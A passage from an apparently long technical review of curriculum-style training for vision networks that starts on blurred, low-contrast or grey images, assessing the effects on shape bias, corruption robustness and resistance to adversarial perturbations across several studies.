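| Training time (days) | 16.64 | 10.32 |
| Computation (GFLOPs) | 493.76 | 219.92 |
| Linear-probe accuracy on clean images (%) | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| Corruption error (%) | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Training time fell by a factor of 1.6 and computation by a factor of 2.25. In their title, Zhang and colleagues claim that the method improves robustness, but here the corruption error barely changed and the clean error rose by 1.6 points. The method is worth using for its savings. (The paper gives the length of the ordinary run as 250 epochs in one place and 200 in another. The computation figures fit equal lengths, because three-quarters of the epochs at a quarter of the cost, plus the rest at full cost, comes to 44% of the original.)

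They ran more detailed tests with a smaller network on ImageNet-100. Each small-to-large run in the next table lasted 200 epochs and left out noise patching.

| Image width in the first stage (pixels) | Accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 70.6 | 13.5 |
| 96 | 77.2 | 12.9 |
| 112 | 78.4 | 13.9 |
| 128 | 77.7 | 13.6 |
| 224 throughout, 250 epochs | 78.6 | 24.0 |

In FastDINOv2, starting at 64 pixels instead of 112 lowered the score by 8 points and saved almost no time. RECLIP lost only one point with 64-pixel images, perhaps because it had far more training data. FastDINOv2's small crops may also have contributed to the drop. If they shrank in proportion to the images, they were only about 27 pixels wide, less than two patches across. The score was slightly lower when training started at 128 pixels than at 112, which suggests that differences of under a point may be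 due to chance.

A long first stage at 112 pixels did not obviously harm the network's use of fine detail. The full method did as well as ordinary training on a task that requires a label for every pixel. In another set of 200-epoch runs, though, accuracy fell as the switch to full-size images came later. It was 78.1% when small images took up 75% of training, 76.8% when they took up 85%, and 69.7% when the network trained only on small images.

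### Did the small images improve robustness?

Zhang and colleagues found that, without noise patching, the small-to-large network was more accurate than an ordinary one on images with altered contrast (55.24% against 51.49%) and less accurate on images with Gaussian noise (29.59% against 32.11%). They concluded that training on small images first had made the network rely more on high frequencies, which would be the opposite of what the second premise predicts. One caption in the paper states the opposite bias, but the accuracies fit the main text because, according to Yin and colleagues, a network that relies on fine detail should lose less accuracy from lowered contrast and more from noise.

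But the ordinary network in this comparison had trained for 250 epochs and the small-to-large one for 200. The table adds an ordinary network trained for 200 epochs. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last two columns are averages calculated from the results for each type of damage.

| Training | Epochs | Clean | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Four types of noise | Other 15 types of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
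| Ordinary | 200 | 73.5 | 45.8 | 21.7 | 22.9 | 43.7 |
| Ordinary | 250 | 78.6 | 51.5 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 50.6 |
| Small-to-large | 200 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 | 30.9 | 50.8 |
| Noise patching only | 200 | 74.1 | 47.8 | 48.7 | 47.4 | 44.3 |
| Small-to-large with noise patching | 200 | 78.4 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 51.7 |

After 200 epochs each, the small-to-large network beat the ordinary one by 9 points on contrast and by 8 on Gaussian noise. It did worse on noise only when compared with the ordinary network's longer run, which gained 10 points on noise from 50 extra epochs. But the small-to-large network had also learned faster and was 5 points more accurate on clean images, which probably explains much of its lead on damaged ones.

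The 250-epoch network is the better comparison for robustness because its clean accuracy is almost the same. Compared with that network, small-to-large training lowered accuracy by about 2 points on noise and raised it by 0.2 points on the other 15 types of damage. Accuracy on images with Gaussian blur fell by 2.4 points, although the network had spent most of its training on images with less detail. Overall, training on small images first changed robustness little. The shift towards high frequencies may be real, but it is small and based on single runs.

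If the effect is real, the change in image size could be one cause. A filter that responds best to stripes repeating every four pixels detects patterns of 28 cycles per image at 112 pixels, but 56 cycles per image at 224 pixels. Moving to full-size images doubles the spatial frequencies, in cycles per image, to which the existing filters respond best, until further training changes the filters. Blurred-to-sharp training doesn't cause this shift, because the images stay the same size. An experimenter could test this explanation by enlarging the small images to 224 pixels during the first stage, but that would lose the reduction in computation.

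Most of the full method's improvement comes from noise patching. FastDINOv2 averaged 52.88% accuracy over all 19 types of damage, 6.04 points higher than the 250-epoch network's 46.84%. The four types of noise accounted for 85% of that gain, improving by 21 to 28 points each, while the other 15 types improved by only 1.1 points on average. Noise patching alone produced the same imbalance, adding 25 points on noise and 0.6 on everything else.

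The gains on noise are not surprising, because the network had been trained on Gaussian noise, one of the corruptions in the test. They are therefore evidence for training on noise rather than on small images. Zhang and colleagues say that their networks are never trained on corrupted images, but this is true only of small-to-large training without noise patching. Noise patching could still be useful to someone who expects noisy photographs, especially as it didn't lower clean accuracy in these runs.

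Noise patching also seems to have worked less well overall on ImageNet-1K than on ImageNet-100, where it raised noise tolerance by 25 points. The same gain on ImageNet-1K, with no losses on other types of damage, would have improved the average over 19 types by about 5 points. The average instead got slightly worse, so either the patching helped much less with noise or the network lost several points on other types of damage. Zhang and colleagues report only the average for ImageNet-1K, so it is unclear which happened.

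## Limiting contrast and colour as well as sharpness

Newborn babies see little detail or contrast and hardly any colour. Lu and colleagues imitated all three limits in a training schedule called the developmental visual diet (DVD), which raised shape bias much more than early blur did. (According to Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026), the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.) Most of the increase came from limiting contrast. The contrast limit also removes fine detail, probably for longer than the blur does, so this result may be weaker evidence against explanations based on blur than it seems.

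### How the schedule works

Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each of the three abilities. Each epoch of training corresponds to an age in months, and a program alters the training images to match eyesight at that age. The networks are always tested on images without these alterations, apart from any damage the test itself adds.

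Acuity sets the width of a Gaussian blur:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x),

where w is the width of the image in pixels and x is acuity as a fraction (20/600 for a newborn, 1 for an adult with normal sight). On a 224-pixel image, σ is about 9 at 20/600, 1.5 at 20/100 and 0.3 in adulthood, which is too little to matter. Relative to image size, the blur starts out as strong as in Vogelsang and colleagues' face experiment.

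Someone with poor contrast sensitivity can't see faint patterns. To imitate this, the program splits each image into striped patterns of different frequencies and deletes those whose power, the square of their amplitude, is below a threshold:

T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1).

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, t is the age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant β sets how strict the threshold is at birth. The constant λ is the age in months after which the divisor starts to grow, making the threshold fall faster. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the program deletes nothing.

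The program limits colour more simply, by blending a greyscale copy of the image with the original. The original's share grows from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

The schedule has three settings, β, λ and α, where α is the number of months that pass in each epoch. A small α keeps the network "young" for more of its training. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations on a dataset of 280,000 images and chose one that favoured accuracy (DVD-P), one that favoured shape reliance (DVD-S) and one in between (DVD-B). They then used the same settings to train ResNet-50s on the much larger ecoset.

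| Training on ecoset | α | β | λ | Shape bias | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | 0.34 | 62.99 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 0.0004 | 50 | 0.70 | 65.03 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 0.0001 | 150 | 0.83 | about 58.7 |
| DVD-S | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.90 | plotted, no figure given |

DVD-P starts with the strictest contrast threshold but moves through the simulated childhood fastest. It doubled shape bias and gained two points of accuracy, so the fifth premise, that the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable, holds easily on this dataset. Jinsi and colleagues' gain on the same dataset nearly vanished when they lowered the learning rate during training. Lu and colleagues give only a single learning rate, so it would be worth checking whether their gain holds with a more usual one.

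DVD-B's shape bias rose, but its accuracy fell by 4.3 points. DVD-S has a shape bias of 0.90, close to the human score of 0.96, and Lu and colleagues chose it knowing that its accuracy would be lower.

### How far to trust the shape scores

Because Lu and colleagues used shape bias to choose the settings, the scores on the smaller dataset (up to 0.94) are somewhat inflated. However, the same settings raised shape bias on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning. The DVD-B settings also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including two vision transformers, and in networks trained without labels.

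The size of the effect depends on the averaging method. Lu and colleagues report the median of the scores for the 16 categories, whereas the original test pools all the answers. Their ordinary ResNet-50 has a median of 0.34, but they put its average shape bias during training at about 0.43. *Getting into Shape* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract by the same team, gives 45% for the ordinary network and 81% for the balanced variant, a rise that is still large but is 36 points instead of 49.

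Averaged over three training runs, the share of shape answers also went up, so the higher score doesn't just reflect worse recognition of textures. Most of the strong preference for shape had appeared by a simulated age of about 20 months, or ten epochs of DVD-B.

### Separating contrast, colour and blur

To find out which limit was responsible, Lu and colleagues trained networks on the DVD-B schedule with every combination of the three.

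| Limits during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Limiting contrast alone raised shape bias by 0.39, more than five times as much as blur alone. Blur and colour limits together added 0.10 without the contrast limit and 0.12 with it, so their contribution is modest but doesn't seem to depend on contrast. In their methods section, Lu and colleagues overstate the effect of contrast alone by describing it as matching the full schedule. It reached a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the full schedule.

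Each score comes from a single training run. The gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is probably too large to be chance, but the 0.03 that colour added to blur could easily be. (The full schedule scores 0.85 here and 0.83 in the main results.)

Limiting contrast again helped the same networks most against common corruptions, across most types of damage. Blur and reduced colour helped with some blurs, especially motion and defocus, and with JPEG compression, but hardly at all with noise or bad weather. Jang and Tong's strong mixed training helped with noise, so the weak result for blur here may be due as much to the training schedule as to blur itself.

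### Why a threshold can remove fur and keep an outline

Lu and colleagues argue that some coarse patterns are more useful than others for recognising shape. When they split the coarse part of an image by strength, the strong patterns showed the overall structure of the object, while the weak ones showed little more than texture. Unlike blur, which keeps both, a contrast threshold keeps only the strong patterns.

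The arithmetic can be worked out for a simple image. Suppose a greyscale image 224 pixels wide has an average brightness of 0.5, and that this average is its strongest component, as it is in most photographs. With β = 0.0001, the threshold at birth is one ten-thousandth of the strongest power, or 1% of the strongest amplitude. A striped pattern survives if its brightness rises and falls by at least 0.01. (Lu and colleagues use both "power" and "amplitude" for what they compare with the threshold. This calculation uses power.)

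If the left half of the image has a brightness of 0.7 and the right half 0.3, the edge between them is a sum of striped patterns at 1, 3, 5 and more cycles per image, with amplitudes of about 0.25 divided by the frequency. The patterns up to 25 cycles keep their full amplitude, so the edge stays fairly sharp.

Random grain with the same standard deviation as the edge, 0.2, has the same total power but spreads it over about 50,000 components, so a typical striped pattern in it has an amplitude of only 0.002. The threshold removes practically all of these components, coarse and fine. A Gaussian blur that halves the amplitude at 25 cycles (σ = 1.7) would leave about a sixth of the grain's standard deviation.

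Fur and grass are irregular, so a threshold should affect them much as it does the grain. A regular texture has nearly all of its power in a few patterns. For example, a checkerboard of alternating light and dark pixels would pass through the threshold intact, even at an amplitude of only 0.01, while the blur would erase it. The threshold removes weak, scattered patterns, which are often but not always texture. An object's outline also loses more than the straight edge in this example does, because it is short and curved, which spreads its power across more patterns.

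### Whether this rules out blur as the explanation

Lu and colleagues conclude that contrast sensitivity, not acuity, plays the central role in their results. This describes the experiment fairly, but it does not imply that removing fine detail is unimportant, because the contrast threshold removes a great deal of that detail.

In a typical photograph, the amplitude of a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its spatial frequency. If the pixels vary by about half the average brightness, most patterns above about nine cycles per image are too weak to pass the contrast threshold at birth. A blur of about σ = 4.6 halves the amplitude at that frequency. The network with only a contrast limit was therefore also trained on images with little fine detail.

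The threshold's effect also fades slowly. Because the threshold applies to power, halving it raises the cut-off only from nine cycles to about 13, and reducing it to a tenth of its starting value raises the cut-off only to about 29. The blur fades much sooner. By the time acuity reaches 20/40, σ is 0.6 and the amplitude halves at about 70 cycles. Lu and colleagues note that contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity and may therefore have a more lasting influence.

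So the contrast-only and blur-only networks differ in how long they go without fine detail as well as in how they lose it. Jang and Tong's strong mixed training, which used blur throughout and no contrast limit, also raised shape bias above 0.6, so blur can achieve more than 0.41. A better test would train one network on a blur schedule that removes as much detail at each age as the contrast threshold does.

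One of Lu and colleagues' checks also casts some doubt on the special role of the threshold. Instead of deleting weak patterns, they multiplied each pattern by the eye's sensitivity to its frequency. This scales faint and strong patterns of the same frequency equally, so it can't separate outlines from fur as the threshold can. Yet shape bias and robustness were similar to those from the original schedule. If this single run is typical, the loss of certain frequencies over a long period may explain more of the effect than the fact that the threshold spares strong edges.

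### Hidden shapes

IllusionBench tests networks on pictures in which the parts of a scene form a hidden shape, such as the buildings of a medieval village arranged to look like a cat. Lu and colleagues used a version with 6,874 images, 16 shapes and 11 kinds of scene. Shape recall is the share of all answers that name the hidden shape, and scene recall is the share that name the scene, so a network can't score well on shape just by failing to recognise the scene.

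| Model | Shape recall (%) | Scene recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 8.71 | about 60 |
| ResNet-50, stylised images | 14.32 | about 60 |
| ResNet-50, DVD-P | 16.43 | 46.32 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 17.13 | about 60 |
| ResNet-50, DVD-S | 36.21 | 20.07 |

DVD-S, trained here on ImageNet, named the hidden shape four times as often as the ordinary network. The network trained on stylised images did much worse, although such training greatly raises shape bias. IllusionBench is therefore a useful check on the shape-bias score. DVD-S does well on it, though about 44% of its answers matched neither the shape nor the scene.

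It is less clear what DVD-S has learned. Blurring a picture by squinting tends to make hidden shapes like these stand out to people, so a network could do well by relying on coarse patterns without understanding how an object's parts fit together. Lu and colleagues describe the result as evidence of true configural processing, or sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams would test that more directly. Networks in general are still weak at this kind of task. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) describes a comparison of over 200 networks, all of which did worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object. It doesn't mention whether any had trained on a developmental schedule.

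Lu and colleagues also report that DVD-S beat three general-purpose AI models, GPT-4o (15.17%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (21.24%) and Llama 4 Scout (12.47%). These models are now well out of date, and the comparison wasn't quite fair. Lu and colleagues write that they explicitly prompted the models to find the shape, but in the prompt given in their methods section they only ask for one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and don't mention a hidden shape, so a model that answered with the scene was following its instructions.

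### Damaged images

DVD-B was more accurate than the ordinary network on all 16 types of image damage in the main test. When the damage was strong, its accuracy was about twice as high under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as high on images with pixelation, JPEG compression, missing pixels or wavy distortion. These results are averages over three training runs. Better general accuracy can't explain them, because DVD-B is less accurate on clean images. In a separate test with a single run, its accuracy on increasingly blurred faces and objects fell about as gradually as people's.

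This improvement is much broader than the one Yoshihara and colleagues got from blurred-to-sharp training, and it extends to noise and snow, where blur alone did little in this study. Lu and colleagues trained all their networks, including the ordinary one, with random changes to brightness, sharpness and blur, so the gains add to some protection that these standard changes already provide.

However, the test leaves out fog, lowered contrast and changes in brightness, all of which are in ImageNet-C. Strong blur did not help with any of them in Jang and Tong's study. A schedule that limits contrast could help, because the network trains on images with fewer patterns. It could also hurt, because the network learns to do without weak patterns, and fog weakens the patterns it relies on too. The threshold wouldn't give the network direct practice with low contrast, because it depends on the strongest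 pattern in each image and leaves strong patterns at full strength. Lu and colleagues chose the types of damage themselves, and these three would have been the most informative to add.

### Does the order matter?

Lu and colleagues trained another network on the same levels of blur, contrast and colour, but shuffled them in time. This network might get images as a ten-year-old would see them in one epoch and as a newborn would see them in the next. From a simulated age of about 20 months, the network trained in the normal order had a higher shape bias than the shuffled one. It also gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers in the middle and later parts of training.

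This is better evidence that order matters than the earlier face and object experiments. Both networks had equal exposure to each level, and each was trained three times. Recency can't easily explain the result either. The network trained in the normal order saw the clearest images last, and these contain the most texture, so it should have had the lower shape bias if the latest images had the most influence.

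However, the experiment measured shape bias, not robustness, and Mummadi and colleagues showed that early training can have a lasting effect on shape bias without improving robustness. Katzhendler and Weinshall found that mixed training gave higher accuracy on blurred faces than blurred-to-sharp training. Both results could be right. The normal order might better teach a preference for shape, while continued training on blurred images might better preserve tolerance of blur.

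The fourth premise is that the preference for shape lasts after the images return to normal. Lu and colleagues state that they trained every model for 300 epochs. At four months per epoch, DVD-P would reach the age of 25 after 75 epochs and then train on unrestricted images for another 225. A shape bias of 0.70 after that would strongly support the premise. But they also say that the full training corresponds to 25 years, and the earlier abstract gives 150 epochs for a schedule of two months per epoch. If training stops at age 25, the networks spend little or no time on fully unrestricted images, and the result is much weaker evidence that the effect lasts.

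The learning rate may matter here too, because small steps give a network less chance to overwrite what it learned early on. Lu and colleagues report a rate of 0.0001, about a thousandth of a common starting rate for a ResNet-50 trained with the same method.

### Colour, sharpness and time in self-supervised learning

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on networks that learn without labels in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. They presented the final version at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. Their schedule, CATDiet, limits colour and acuity but not contrast. Colour increases over five stages, and the blur falls from σ = 4 to zero on 224-pixel images. The T stands for temporality, an extra training goal that pushes the network to respond similarly to neighbouring video frames, which show the same object from slightly different angles.

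The network was a ResNet trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match altered versions of the same image and tell them apart from other images. In the training videos, the viewpoint circled around objects from ten categories. A linear probe then measured accuracy on clean images and on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The table shows errors relative to those of a reference model, and lower values are better.

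| Part of the schedule | Corruption error | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Sharpness only | 86.9 | 55.8 |
| Neighbouring frames only | 86.2 | 60.9 |
| All three | 72.0 | 72.9 |

Blur was the least useful of the three on both measures. Combining them also helped more than the sum of their separate effects. A network trained on the original images, without limits on colour, had a corruption error of 90.8. With that as the baseline for all three, the separate improvements add up to 14.5 points, while the combined schedule improved by 18.8.

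The order of the stages also mattered. For colour, the corruption error was 84.8 in the normal order, 87.3 with the stages shuffled and 94.1 in reverse. The reversed result is weak evidence for an effect of order, since that network finished on nearly grey images and the test images are in colour. The shuffled network is a better comparison, but it trained on a mixture until the end, while the network trained in the normal order finished on normal images.

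A longer schedule called CombDiet avoids this problem. It uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training and standard training for the rest, and keeps the training objective for neighbouring frames throughout. Cai and colleagues compared it with a version that shuffled the stages in the first part only, so both versions finished with the same standard training. They trained a ResNet and a vision transformer (ViT) with each of two learning methods, SimCLR and DINO, on images from a camera worn on a young child's head. The table shows corruption error on 15 ImageNet categories, averaged over three runs.

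| Method and network | Standard training | Shuffled start | Normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ViT | 77.0 | 80.2 | 71.5 |
| SimCLR, ResNet | 71.3 | 73.2 | 64.8 |
| DINO, ViT | 70.2 | 77.5 | 70.3 |
| DINO, ResNet | 77.4 | 89.6 | 66.7 |

The normal order beat the shuffled start by at least seven points in every case, even though 70% of the training came after that start. This is the clearest sign so far that the order of early images can have a lasting effect on robustness to common corruptions. The advantage over standard training is less certain because it disappears for DINO with a ViT, and some of the gain in the other three cases may come from the goal for neighbouring frames, which standard training lacked. Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs ranged from 1.9 points lower to 1.0 points higher than with standard training.

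The evidence on shape is weaker. The normal order gave higher shape scores than the shuffled start in all four cases, by 2 to 11 points. Cai and colleagues calculated every network's score as a share of the same set of images, so a network could not raise its score just by giving fewer texture answers. But the test covered only three categories, and the highest score was 45%. On black silhouettes, the SimCLR ResNet did worse with CombDiet than with standard training (41% against 54%).

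Seeing an object from many angles may itself teach a network about shape. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), transformers trained on what an agent sees as it moves around switched from relying on colour to relying on shape, and the variety of views caused the switch. The benefit of neighbouring frames in CATDiet may therefore have little to do with infants' poor eyesight.

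### What early grey, blurred images leave behind

*Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports a simpler experiment with colour and blur. Versions of AlexNet trained on ImageNet for 200 epochs under one of two schedules, with five runs of each. One schedule used greyscale, low-resolution images for the first 100 epochs and sharp colour images for the rest, and the other used sharp colour images throughout.

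The networks that started with limited images ended up with a much stronger shape bias. More of their first-layer filters responded to coarse patterns and ignored colour, and these filters survived 100 epochs of training on normal images. But in Jang and Tong's object network, the large receptive fields shrank again during later training. The difference may come from the longer first stage (100 epochs instead of ten at the strongest blur) or from the colour. Jang and Tong's images were grey throughout, so their network had to use the same grey filters for sharper images, whereas the network here could use other filters for the new colour information.

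To test whether the coarse grey filters contributed to the preference for shape, the researchers switched off some first-layer filters. Removing fewer than a quarter of them, starting with the least colour-sensitive, eliminated the preference. Removing the same number of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. This links the early images to the later preference for shape, although removing the grey filters also greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

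The activity in every layer of these networks changed less when the researchers blurred an image or removed its colour. That is a promising sign for robustness, but the study didn't test accuracy on common corruptions. It also didn't include a shuffled schedule or a network that started with blur or greyscale alone. The networks that started with limited images needed more epochs to reach a stable loss.

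All three studies found that limiting several aspects of early vision can have effects that last into later training. The two that separated the factors found that blur contributed less than other parts of the schedule, and both of these also found that the normal order worked better than a shuffled one. Limiting colour reduced corruption error in CATDiet about as much as the other parts did, but added almost nothing to shape bias in Lu and colleagues' experiment. These results may not conflict, since one measured robustness and the other shape. Limiting contrast had the largest effect in this group of studies, but only Lu and colleagues tried it, so the result still needs an independent test.

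## How much protection against adversarial perturbations

Training on blurred images makes a network slightly harder to attack. It raised accuracy under attack by 3 to 8 points in experiments by Jang and Tong and by Raj and colleagues. Lu and colleagues' developmental schedule raised it by 19 to 28 points, but only against very faint perturbations, mostly about a quarter of one brightness step. The usual test uses perturbations of up to eight steps, and adversarial training is the main method that protects against perturbations of that size.

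### What a convincing test needs

A result about adversarial robustness means little without the size of the perturbation. There are two common ways to measure size. If δᵢ is the change to pixel value i, then

L∞ size = the largest |δᵢ|, and L2 size = √(Σ δᵢ²).

An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, while an L2 limit caps the total change, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. The most common test uses an L∞ limit of 8/255, so each pixel value can change by up to eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

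Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. If PGD fails to fool a network, a version with more steps may succeed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness.

The attack also has to suit the defence. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and some defences make that gradient useless without removing the network's weaknesses, a problem called gradient masking. Adding random noise to the input can do this. Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases the loss at an average rate of 0.1, but the noise makes single measurements of this rate vary with a standard deviation of 1. A single measurement then has the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't average may conclude that a vulnerable network is robust.

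Gradient masking is less of a worry with blur training than with defences that alter the test images, because blur training changes only the training images and produces an ordinary network. The main weakness of the evidence for blur training is the size of the perturbations tested.

### Blur training under attack

The table gives the main results. The figures for the blur curriculum are calculated from attack success rates.

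| Training | Attack | Size | Accuracy after ordinary training (%) | Accuracy after this training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Tong, strong blur | PGD | L∞ 0.001 | 13.6 | 19.6 |
| Jang and Tong, strong blur | PGD | L2 1 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| Raj and colleagues, blur curriculum | PGD | 2/255 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, DVD-B | FGSM | L∞ 0.001 | 17 | 40 |
| Lu and colleagues, DVD-B | PGD | L∞ 0.001 | 11 | 39 |
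| Lu and colleagues, DVD-B | One gradient step | L2 0.3 | 13 | 32 |

Jang and Tong don't state the scale for their limit of 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step and about a thirtieth of 8/255. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the attacked image would round the perturbation away. Jang and Tong also normalised their images by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation. If they applied the limit after that, the real perturbation was about four times smaller.

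Their L2 attack was larger, allowing perturbations with an L2 size of up to 1. On a 224 × 224 greyscale image, a perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.001 has an L2 size of at most 0.001 × 224, or about 0.22. Training with weak blur raised accuracy under the L2 attack from 4.47% to 7.14%, and training with strong blur raised it to 12.04%. The gains are statistically reliable across the eight network designs, but the strong-blur networks still misclassified about 88% of the attacked images.

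Both attacks used 15 steps of 0.001 each. In the L∞ test, each step was as large as the whole perturbation budget, so the search was crude. Smaller steps might have lowered the accuracy of all the networks.

Raj and colleagues report that the attack's success rate fell from 54.31% with ordinary training to 50.37% with their curriculum. They don't report accuracy under attack, but it can be calculated if "success rate" has its usual meaning, the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. Accuracy under attack would then be 43.2% with ordinary training (94.57% clean accuracy × 0.4569). The curriculum would raise it by 3 points, a gain small enough that part of it could be chance. The attack's strength is hard to judge because the main text gives its size but not the number of steps.

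These networks withstood perturbations of two brightness steps much better than Jang and Tong's withstood a quarter of a step. Image size probably explains a good part of this difference. Under Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' square-root rule, a 224-pixel greyscale image should be about four times as easy to attack as a 32-pixel colour one. ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, so there are many more wrong answers close to the right one.

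Smoothing the network's internal signals protected it better than blurring its input, and reduced the attack success rate to 46.23%. FixRes, which starts training at a low resolution, raised the rate to 59.24%. This is only one result on small images, but it provides no evidence that starting at a low resolution protects a network from attacks.

Raj and colleagues also attacked networks that combined the curriculum with other training methods. Accuracy under attack is again a calculation from their figures.

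| Method | Attack success, alone → with curriculum (%) | Accuracy under attack, alone → with curriculum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 68.01 → 57.89 | 30.6 → 39.7 |
| CutMix | 73.55 → 69.39 | 25.4 → 29.1 |
| RandAugment | 52.06 → 49.04 | 45.6 → 47.9 |
| AutoAugment | 52.82 → 45.79 | 44.9 → 50.9 |
| Adversarial training | 21.01 → 21.36 | 74.1 → 71.6 |

The curriculum helped most with MixUp, which had made the network much easier to attack. Even so, a network trained with both was still more vulnerable than one trained normally. AutoAugment with the curriculum gave the best result without adversarial training. Raj and colleagues did not report attacks on a network trained with constant blur, so it is unclear whether starting with blur matters here.

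### Why the developmental schedule did better

Lu and colleagues report much larger gains. Averaged over three training runs, DVD-B kept about two-thirds of its clean accuracy under PGD (39%, down from roughly 58.7%), while the ordinary network kept about a sixth. However, the strongest L∞ attack they tried was the same nominal size as Jang and Tong's. They give other limits in the same series as 1/255 and 4/255, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1, so the perturbations were again about a quarter of a brightness step. They don't give the number of PGD steps.

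Blur accounts for little of this protection. Limiting contrast alone protected networks better than limiting sharpness or colour alone, and limiting all three worked best. Each of these networks was trained only once. DVD-S, which spends longest on the early stages, was harder to attack than DVD-B, and DVD-P was easier to attack than DVD-B.

Contrast might matter most because weak patterns were the easiest to overwrite in the earlier linear example, and the network can't learn to depend on them while the contrast threshold is in force. But this doesn't explain why the network resisted attacks about as well when Lu and colleagues replaced the threshold with their sensitivity-based scaling, which doesn't single out weak patterns.

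Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to "black-box attacks", which normally means attacks by someone who can't see inside the network. Their attacks were Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise, so these results belong with those on common corruptions. DVD-B was about 50% more accurate than the ordinary network under the strongest Gaussian and uniform noise, and about three times as accurate under the strongest impulse noise.

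### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims directly at the worst case. For every batch of training images, the program computes an attack on the network as it currently stands, then trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise

average over training images of max L(w; x + δ, y), with δ no larger than ε,

where x is the image, y its label and L the loss. Blur training has no such inner search, so nothing in it specifically penalises a weakness that an attacker could find.

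Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each step of the search for a perturbation requires another pass through the network. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, it took 4.62 times as long as DVD training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) lists the leading entries as of August 2024. At a perturbation size of 8/255, an adversarially trained network ranked first on each CIFAR dataset, with 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that ordinary networks score close to zero at this size, even when the predictions of ten are combined. None of the three studies of blurred training images tested its networks at 8/255.

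In Raj and colleagues' tests, adding the blur curriculum to adversarial training left attack success about the same (21.36% against 21.01%) and raised clean error by nearly 3 points, so the combined network did worse on both clean and attacked images. One likely reason is that adversarial training already discourages a network from using faint, fine patterns, so blur adds little protection and removes useful detail. Wang and colleagues found smooth filters in an adversarially trained network, which fits this explanation.

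Lu and colleagues call their schedule a competitive alternative to adversarial training, which is reasonable for common corruptions. DVD-B matched or beat their adversarially trained networks on most kinds of damage, though not on JPEG compression, and was about twice as accurate under strong impulse noise. The claim is much less well supported for deliberate attacks. The adversarially trained networks resisted gradient-based attacks well. Two of them had trained on perturbations about 4 and 16 times as large as the strongest L∞ attack in the test, so the test could not show how the methods compare against larger perturbations.

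### Perturbations that blur leaves intact

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, split perturbations into wave patterns of different frequencies and measured how well attacks work when they can use only some of them. On ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide, one version of the attack used only coarse, low-frequency patterns, up to about 64 cycles per image in each direction, which make up 18% of all the patterns. Other versions used the same number of patterns from the middle frequencies, from the high frequencies or at random. Low frequencies worked best in every comparison, so their advantage did not come merely from the attack having fewer patterns to search through.

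Sharma and colleagues mainly attacked the four best defences from a 2017 competition, which cleaned each image before passing it to adversarially trained networks. The winner used a trained denoiser, and another team used median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. Sharma and colleagues put each cleaning step in front of the same adversarially trained network. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as an undefended one, and the winning denoiser added no protection.

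Limiting the attack to low frequencies did not help the attacker against the undefended network, so low frequencies are not a special weakness of neural networks. The defences had reduced vulnerability to high-frequency perturbations but left vulnerability to low-frequency ones about the same.

These defences are old, and a stronger adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 did not have the same gap. The next table shows its results under a ten-step PGD attack of 8/255.

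| Highest frequency in the perturbation (cycles per image, each direction) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| 15.5 (no restriction) | 54.6 |
| 11.5 | 48.1 |
| 7.5 | 46.4 |
| 3.5 | 37.0 |
| 1.5 | 26.5 |

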